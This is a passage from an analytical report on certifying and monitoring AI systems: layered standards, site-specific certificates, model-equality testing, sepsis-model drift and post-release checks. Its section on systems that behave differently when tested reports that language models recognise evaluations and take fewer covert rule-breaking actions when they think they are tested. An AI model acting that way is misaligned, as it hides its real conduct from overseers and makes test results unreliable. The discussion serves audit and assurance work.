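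A hospital that buys a language model cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. It may not even know when the model changes, because suppliers can alter the weights, safety filters and built-in instructions after release (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *LAAF*). *No new acronyms required*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends strong contractual controls on AI suppliers and testing by the buyer before use. This works for a large hospital group with lawyers and data scientists, but a small school has neither. No buyer's test can fully replace the training records either, since good results may only mean that the model saw similar questions in training. An assessor with a legal right to the supplier's files could check them once on behalf of many buyers.

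### Shared methods, separate thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. Horizontal standards would specify how to manage risks, run tests and record evidence for any AI system. A "profile" for each sector or application would add the measures, operating conditions and thresholds.

One example is robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when conditions change. The horizontal standard would define tests for unfamiliar inputs, stress, and calibration (whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right). A profile for medical triage would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates and require good calibration in each demographic group. A profile for railways would use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could reuse their tools and staff, and a company that sells to both industries would have to learn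 only one set of methods.

Language models complicate this because they may answer the same question differently on different runs. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define a reproducible test as one whose measurements stay stable, even if the outputs differ. The laboratory first fixes the software version and the random settings to get a baseline. It then varies the conditions in a controlled way and reports how much the results vary. Suppose five runs give sensitivities of 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, and the profile requires 91%. The system passes on its average of 92% but fails on its worst run, so the profile has to specify which one counts.

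Tamponi and colleagues similarly propose adding a catalogue of possible disturbances for each domain, and a public collection of good test methods that companies could help update between editions of the standard. They argue that the Commission's request to the standards bodies already permits this, because it allows specifications for particular domains and asks for at least a range of technical options. However, a report from the Commission's own research centre preferred a few horizontal standards, with sector additions only where strictly necessary.

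Some sector standards could serve as a starting point, including BS 30440 for AI in healthcare and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. Safety cases can also be divided into reusable parts and parts specific to one setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes argument modules that a maker can reuse in another setting after replacing the specific claims and evidence.

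The layered proposal is the most convincing answer to the complaint about duplicate rules, but neither team reports a trial of it. Its value depends on whether the profiles contain numbers, and the draft European standard on quality management contained none. A clinical profile that required only "suitable sensitivity" would give a maker no more guidance than the AI Act already does.

### One system, one site, one function

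*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something much narrower, a certificate that would allow one system to do one job in one place, such as a particular clinical function in a particular hospital. The application would describe the model, its data, its intended use, the actions it can take, who supervises it and how it can be shut down.

An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (whether it does what its users and regulators intend), effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. Each score would have to reach a threshold set for that country and field, so a highly accurate system with no off switch would still fail. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to reach the threshold. The certificate would expire, and an authority could suspend it after an incident or a significant change. Insurers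 could refuse to cover uncertified systems.

The proposal handles differences between settings well. The skin-lesion classifier gave very different results in a specialist clinic and a phone app, and under the proposal a certificate for one would not cover the other. Requiring every score to pass is also better than using a single average, as China does.

The details need more work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes by scoring high. Read literally, this would make it easier for more dangerous systems to pass, so the scale presumably has to run the other way. The proposal also relies on cryptographic fingerprints to expose fake audits, but a fingerprint only shows whether a file has changed since it was recorded, not whether the report was false from the start.

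The larger problem is that a single site may see too few cases. A clinic that sees 20 relevant cancers a year would need ten years to collect the 200 that gave the skin-lesion classifier a reasonably precise result. A chain of 200 clinics using three AI functions would need 600 certificates. A site-specific scheme is practical only if most of the evidence can come from elsewhere, supplemented by a smaller local check.

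### One language model, three uses

Suppose a developer sells the same language model to three customers. A hospital group uses it to sort patients' messages by urgency, a recruitment company to rank applicants, and a tutoring company to help 12-year-olds with mathematics.

| Evidence | Can the three customers share it? | What each must gather anew |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and training records | Yes, while all three use the same version | A record of its own instructions, filters and data |
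| Protection of the model against theft and tampering | Mostly | Attacks through patients' messages, CVs or uploaded homework |
| General language ability | Only to help choose a model | Tests on descriptions of symptoms, on CVs or on children's writing |
| Accuracy | No | Missed emergencies; good applicants ranked too low; what pupils learn |
| Bias | The method, but not the result | Results for the groups of patients, applicants or pupils affected |
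| Human oversight | No | Trials with nurses, recruiters, or teachers and parents |
| Monitoring | The logging software | Follow-up of patients told to wait, rejected applicants or pupils |

A general error rate is little help to the hospital. Suppose patients send 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them about emergencies, and the model sorts 2% of all messages wrongly. Those 200 errors could all be minor complaints marked as urgent, which would waste nurses' time, or they could include all 100 emergencies. The hospital has to test the model on real or realistic messages with known outcomes and count missed emergencies separately.

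For the recruiter, the error that matters most is ranking a good applicant below the cut-off, and nobody can count these errors directly. The company can still change the name on a CV, or the order in which the model reads the CVs, and see whether the ranking changes. It should also calculate the impact ratio at the cut-off its clients use.

An AI tutor can fail by giving a correct answer, because a pupil who copies it may learn nothing. The right test is probably to give the tutor to some pupils at random, then examine all the pupils without it a few weeks later. Results from medical or hiring tests would not help predict the outcome.

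Sometimes the customers can use the same measure but need different thresholds. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a check that measures the share of an answer's claims that a trusted reference supports. If a medical guideline supports three of four claims, the answer scores 0.75, and a system with a threshold of 0.85 sends it to a person for review. The tutoring company could run the same check against a textbook and choose a lower threshold if it found that the check was holding up too many harmless answers. A layered standard would define the check once and leave the threshold to each profile.

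Researchers disagree about how much evidence from one deployment can be reused in another. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) holds that none can. For evidence about what a system does in its job, this is right across the three uses, but it seems too strict for two hospitals that use the same version of a system for the same job. For driverless vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, keep the old evidence when the surroundings change but give it less weight.

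A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the effect. Suppose the triage program has handled 3,000 emergencies at one hospital and 300 at a second without missing any. By the 3/*n* rule, the second hospital's data alone put the miss rate below 1%. If each case from the first hospital counts as a fifth of a case, the total is 0.2 × 3,000 + 300 = 900, and the bound falls to about 0.33%. Counting the first hospital's cases in full would lower it to 0.09%. Because the bound varies elevenfold with the weight, the assessor should ask how similar the two hospitals' patients, languages and staff are, and the second hospital should fix the weight before it sees the new results.

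Evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) replayed the history of 714 public projects in which software rebuilds a model step by step. Reusing the result of any step whose listed inputs had not changed avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the saved changes, this method reused a result that was no longer valid, because the developers had left an input off the list. The steps that evaluated the model were the most at risk of this error. If the hospital's list covers its own instructions but omits the supplier's model version, its old test results will still look valid after the supplier updates the model.

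*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that after a model is replaced, a company should need to redo only the evidence that depends on it. The same approach would avoid much of the retesting after a change to a login screen, but little of it after a change of language model, since every result about triage, ranking or tutoring depends on the model.

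### Where sector standards have worked

Sector standards have worked best when the AI system's task is stable. IDx-DR, unlike a medical chatbot, does one fixed task, so the FDA could write controls that competitors also had to meet.

Someone must also be able to measure the harm. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are easy to count and compare with those of human drivers. An unfair job rejection looks like any other, which is one reason New York's law measures selection rates rather than whether employers chose well.

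Incident reporting must be mandatory because companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. Reports can also reveal problems that audits miss, as surgeons' reports of ruptured PIP implants did.

The regulator must be able and willing to withdraw its approval, as California did with Cruise. The power to recall is weaker if the maker designs the remedy and nobody else tests it before release.

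None of these conditions requires the standard to be sector-specific. Regulators in aviation, medicine and transport had long experience before those sectors used AI, and eight cases are too few to separate the effect of a narrow standard from the effect of a strong regulator. Giving a detailed hiring standard to a department that acts only on complaints would probably change little. Of the three uses in the example, triage comes closest to meeting the conditions, provided the hospital follows up with the patients it told to wait. A hiring regulator would first need employers to report results for whole groups of applicants. Many places would first have to decide who regulates the tutor.

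## Checking that the system in use is still the one that was certified

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Anyone who relies on the certificate a year later needs to know whether the system is the same, whether people are using it in the same conditions, and whether it still behaves as it did in the test. The answers can differ. For example, the hospital's program for sorting patients' messages could run on the same model and still get worse because a new virus has changed the symptoms patients describe.

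### Is it the same system?

A user who holds the system's files can easily check that they match the certified version. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and the designers of standard hash functions aim to make it infeasible to create another file with the same hash. If the assessor records the hash on the certificate, the user can compute the hash of the files in use and compare the two.

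Someone who swaps the file could also swap the published hash, so developers sign their hashes with a secret key. Google (2025), together with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a software library for this. The OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, later made the signature format a standard. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that the signed statement lists every file with its hash. The user's computer checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If they match, the developer issued these files and nobody has altered them since. But a developer can also sign a version other than the certified one, so the user still has to compare the hash with the one on the certificate.

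The model often runs in another company's data centre, so the user never holds the files. Hardware attestation extends the check to this case. The provider loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor hashes the loaded model and signs the result with a key that the chipmaker built in. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which auditors also run their safety tests inside such an environment and publish the signed results in a public register. Users can then verify that they are dealing with the model that was tested. The prototype uses Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

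The provider has to agree to all this and own suitable hardware. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the model must run inside the sealed environment in everyday use as well as in testing, and this takes so much extra computing that the method is only practical for a few critical systems. A provider could instead supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such proofs still take a great deal of computing for large language models.

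A matching hash shows only that the hashed parts are unchanged. Suppose the hospital's program consists of a language model, a page of instructions, a tool that looks up each patient's medicines, and a library of clinical guidelines. If an administrator deletes the instruction to treat chest pain as urgent, the model's hash stays the same.

Deployed systems have changed in ways that a hash of their weights would not detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

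The hospital can also hash its instructions, filters and tool settings. Hashing is less useful for the guidelines, which are supposed to change, or for a medicines tool that another company runs and updates, because the hash would differ every week without showing whether the difference mattered. For these parts, the hospital can keep dated copies so that an investigator can reconstruct the text the model received. It can also decide in advance which changes need a new test, as a change control plan does for a medical device.

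### Comparing answers from a distance

Without attestation, a customer sees only the model's answers. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies will often answer the same question differently, and one mismatch is no evidence of a swap. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore send the same prompts many times to a reference copy and to the provider's service (the endpoint), then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

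To do this, the tester lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is

agreement within the reference answers + agreement within the endpoint's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

Suppose any two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average. Answers from an endpoint running the certified model should agree with one another and with the reference answers at the same rate, so the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If the endpoint's answers agree with one another at 26 positions but with the reference answers at only 18, the distance is 20 + 26 − (2 × 18) = 10. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can randomly divide all the answers into two groups many times and count how often the distance between the groups is at least 10.

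Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the real model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company.

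Different answers are not always worse. On programming problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

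The test is also weaker if a provider uses a substitute model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a method that is better at detecting this. But honest providers differ in their settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, all of which affect the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm, allowed for these settings and tried adapted versions of both earlier tests. Neither had any power to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of 200 requests.

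The study's own method first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, then counts the individual answers that remain very unlikely for the claimed model. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but almost never in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

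These methods need a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, whose weights only the developer has, an assessor could save a set of answers on the day of certification and use those as the reference. Chauvin and colleagues have made this kind of check very cheap. They look for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the weights can make the model begin with the same word every time. If an unchanged model gives each word half the time, three answers to one such prompt will all begin with the same word a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts that the researchers use is about one in 1,000.

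The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that can detect a single step of further training, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many providers don't release.

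An alarm from such a sensitive check is a reason to repeat the certification tests, or at least to ask whether the change counts as a "substantial modification" under EU law. It doesn't show that the system has become worse, because the check will also pick up a harmless server upgrade.

### Are the conditions the same?

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example of a system that performed much worse in new hospitals than its maker had reported. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, built the model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was not an FDA-cleared device, as Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022) note in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA stated in 2022 that software giving a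 risk score for a condition should count as a medical device. The agency has since revised its guidance on such software.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluates a model developed by Epic, using data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

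The two evaluations also measured the model differently, so the move to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores given after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. MedCity News (2021) reported Epic's reply that the study ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model.

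Later results show more clearly how much the model's performance depends on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65. One of these studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses, according to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it detected only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments.

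Drift, strictly, is a change over time, and the COVID-19 pandemic caused it suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, but the sepsis model's daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker. But hospitals could tell from the alert counts that something had changed, without waiting for diagnoses.

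A hospital can compare its current patients every day with those in the certification test by age, ward or missing measurements, and track how often the system raises an alert. These checks are quick and inexpensive, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a new laboratory machine may change the inputs without harming accuracy, while a new treatment may change which patients develop sepsis but barely change the inputs.

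Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But to detect 60% of cases, one health system needed a cut-off score of 14 and another needed 37. Each site had also adjusted the model using data from its own past patients. This probably makes the model fit local conditions better, but the sites end up running slightly different models, so no single hash or test result covers all of them.

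### Does it still behave as it did in the test?

The direct way to find out is to measure performance again. Suppose an eye-screening system had a sensitivity of 87% when a regulator certified it, about the same as IDx-DR, and its true sensitivity has since fallen to 80%. The clinics want a test that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects this fall 80% of the time. The number of confirmed cases they need is

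*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.87 − 0.80))² ≈ 162

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 5% of patients have the disease, the clinics must screen about 3,240 people to find 162 cases. That would take four and a half years at one clinic that screens 60 patients a month, or just over a month across a chain of 50 such clinics.

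Detecting a fall from 87% to 85% would take about 1,820 cases, which would require testing about 36,400 patients. Detecting the larger fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take about 32,400 patients in all. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the chain repeats the test every month on new patients, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changes.

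All 3,240 patients need a reliable diagnosis, including those the system cleared. With a specificity of 90%, the system would flag about 440 people and clear about 2,800. About 21 of those cleared would have the disease if sensitivity were still 87%, and about 32 if it had fallen to 80%. Specialists would therefore have to examine about 2,800 cleared people to detect a difference of about 11 missed cases.

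Few clinics will do this, and partial follow-up can hide the fall completely. Suppose the clinics confirm every case that the system flags but discover only half of the cases it misses. If the system detects 80 of every 100 people with the disease, the clinics record 80 detected cases and only 10 of the 20 missed ones. The sensitivity appears to be 80/90, or 89%, which is higher than the certified figure. If missed cases take a year to emerge, the result also describes the system as it was a year ago, perhaps two versions earlier.

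The clinics can avoid both errors by promptly examining a random sample of the people the system cleared. But a sample of 280 would contain only two or three missed cases, so they would have to keep sampling for a long time.

Treatment can distort the figures too. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, a system warns doctors about 80 of them, and early antibiotics prevent it in 30 of those 80. The records will show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the system detected 50. Its sensitivity will appear to be 71% instead of 80%, because the 30 prevented cases aren't counted.

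A system can also look better than it is by picking up what doctors already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of Epic's model on 77,000 patients. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, when doctors already suspected it. Counting only earlier predictions corrects this error. Correcting for successful treatment is harder because it would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors received no alerts, and a hospital that trusts the alerts will be reluctant to withhold them.

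### Systems that behave differently when tested

These calculations assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, which was not true of some diesel cars sold by Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

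Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving two of its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Depending on the car and the route, emissions were roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. A hash check would not have exposed the fraud, because the certified cars contained the same software as the cars on the road. More laboratory tests would have produced the same clean results. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars.

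Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars behave differently in tests, but a language model can come to do so without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

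Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated a situation as a test. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. Models also mistake real situations for tests, as when Anthropic's models discounted evidence that the computers they were attacking were real.

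Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 4% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then measure

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%

This is less than a third of the real rate. Running more tests would not correct the underestimate, just as it would not correct an error in a driving simulator. The problem mainly affects general-purpose models and agents. A program that receives only a photograph of a retina has much less information with which to detect a test, unless someone has designed it to do so.

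### Methods for checking systems in use

| Method | What it can detect | Who must grant access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced checks on live systems | A changed system, or behaviour that differs from the official test | Nobody, if the assessor can use the service as an ordinary customer; otherwise the organisation that runs it | Rare failures |
| Shadow testing | Differences between two versions on the same real cases | The organisation that uses the system, and usually the supplier | How people respond to the output |
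| Incident reporting | Serious failures that nobody thought to test for | Makers and users, who hold the information | Harm that nobody notices |
| Staged release | Common faults, before they reach everyone | The maker, which controls the release | Rare or slow harm |
| Certificates that expire | Nothing directly, but renewal can require a new test | The certificate holder, who must cooperate to renew | Changes between renewals |

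Unannounced checks are the closest equivalent to testing the Volkswagens on the road. An assessor with an ordinary account can send a chatbot realistic requests with known right answers. Checking a hospital system this way would put fictitious patients in the live records, which could mislead staff, so the hospital has to agree to the check, but as few people as possible should know when it will happen. The assessor can also review a random sample of tasks the system has already done for real users. This avoids the problem of systems recognising tests, but it requires access to private records and someone who can judge whether the work was right.

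Wong and colleagues could use shadow testing because the first version of Epic's model kept running in the background after the four health systems switched to the second. They compared both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. Nobody acted on the old version's scores, so they couldn't influence treatment, although the new version's alerts could. Shadow testing is less suitable for an agent that books appointments or edits records, because each step depends on the real result of the one before.

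Incident reporting works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the system, which is likely after a car crash but not after a missed eye disease. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) calls the FDA's monitoring of AI devices after release "highly passive" because it relies on makers to report problems.

In a staged release, the more users each stage has, the rarer the faults the maker can detect. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a first stage with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while one with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance. Both figures assume that someone notices the harm immediately. The early users should also resemble the later ones. Technically advanced hospitals often volunteer first, and they may be the least likely to have trouble. A regulator can make staged release a condition of approval, but it will learn little unless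 it also requires the maker to share the results.

An expiry date gives the certificate holder a reason to grant access, because refusing means losing the certificate. Saparning would make certificates digital, so that a hospital or insurer could check automatically whether they were still valid. How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. The chain of 50 clinics could retest its eye-screening system every year, but a single clinic would need to pool its data with others.

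In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. If each organisation had needed a certificate that expired after three years and required a local test for renewal, it would by then have had to show that the model worked on its own patients.
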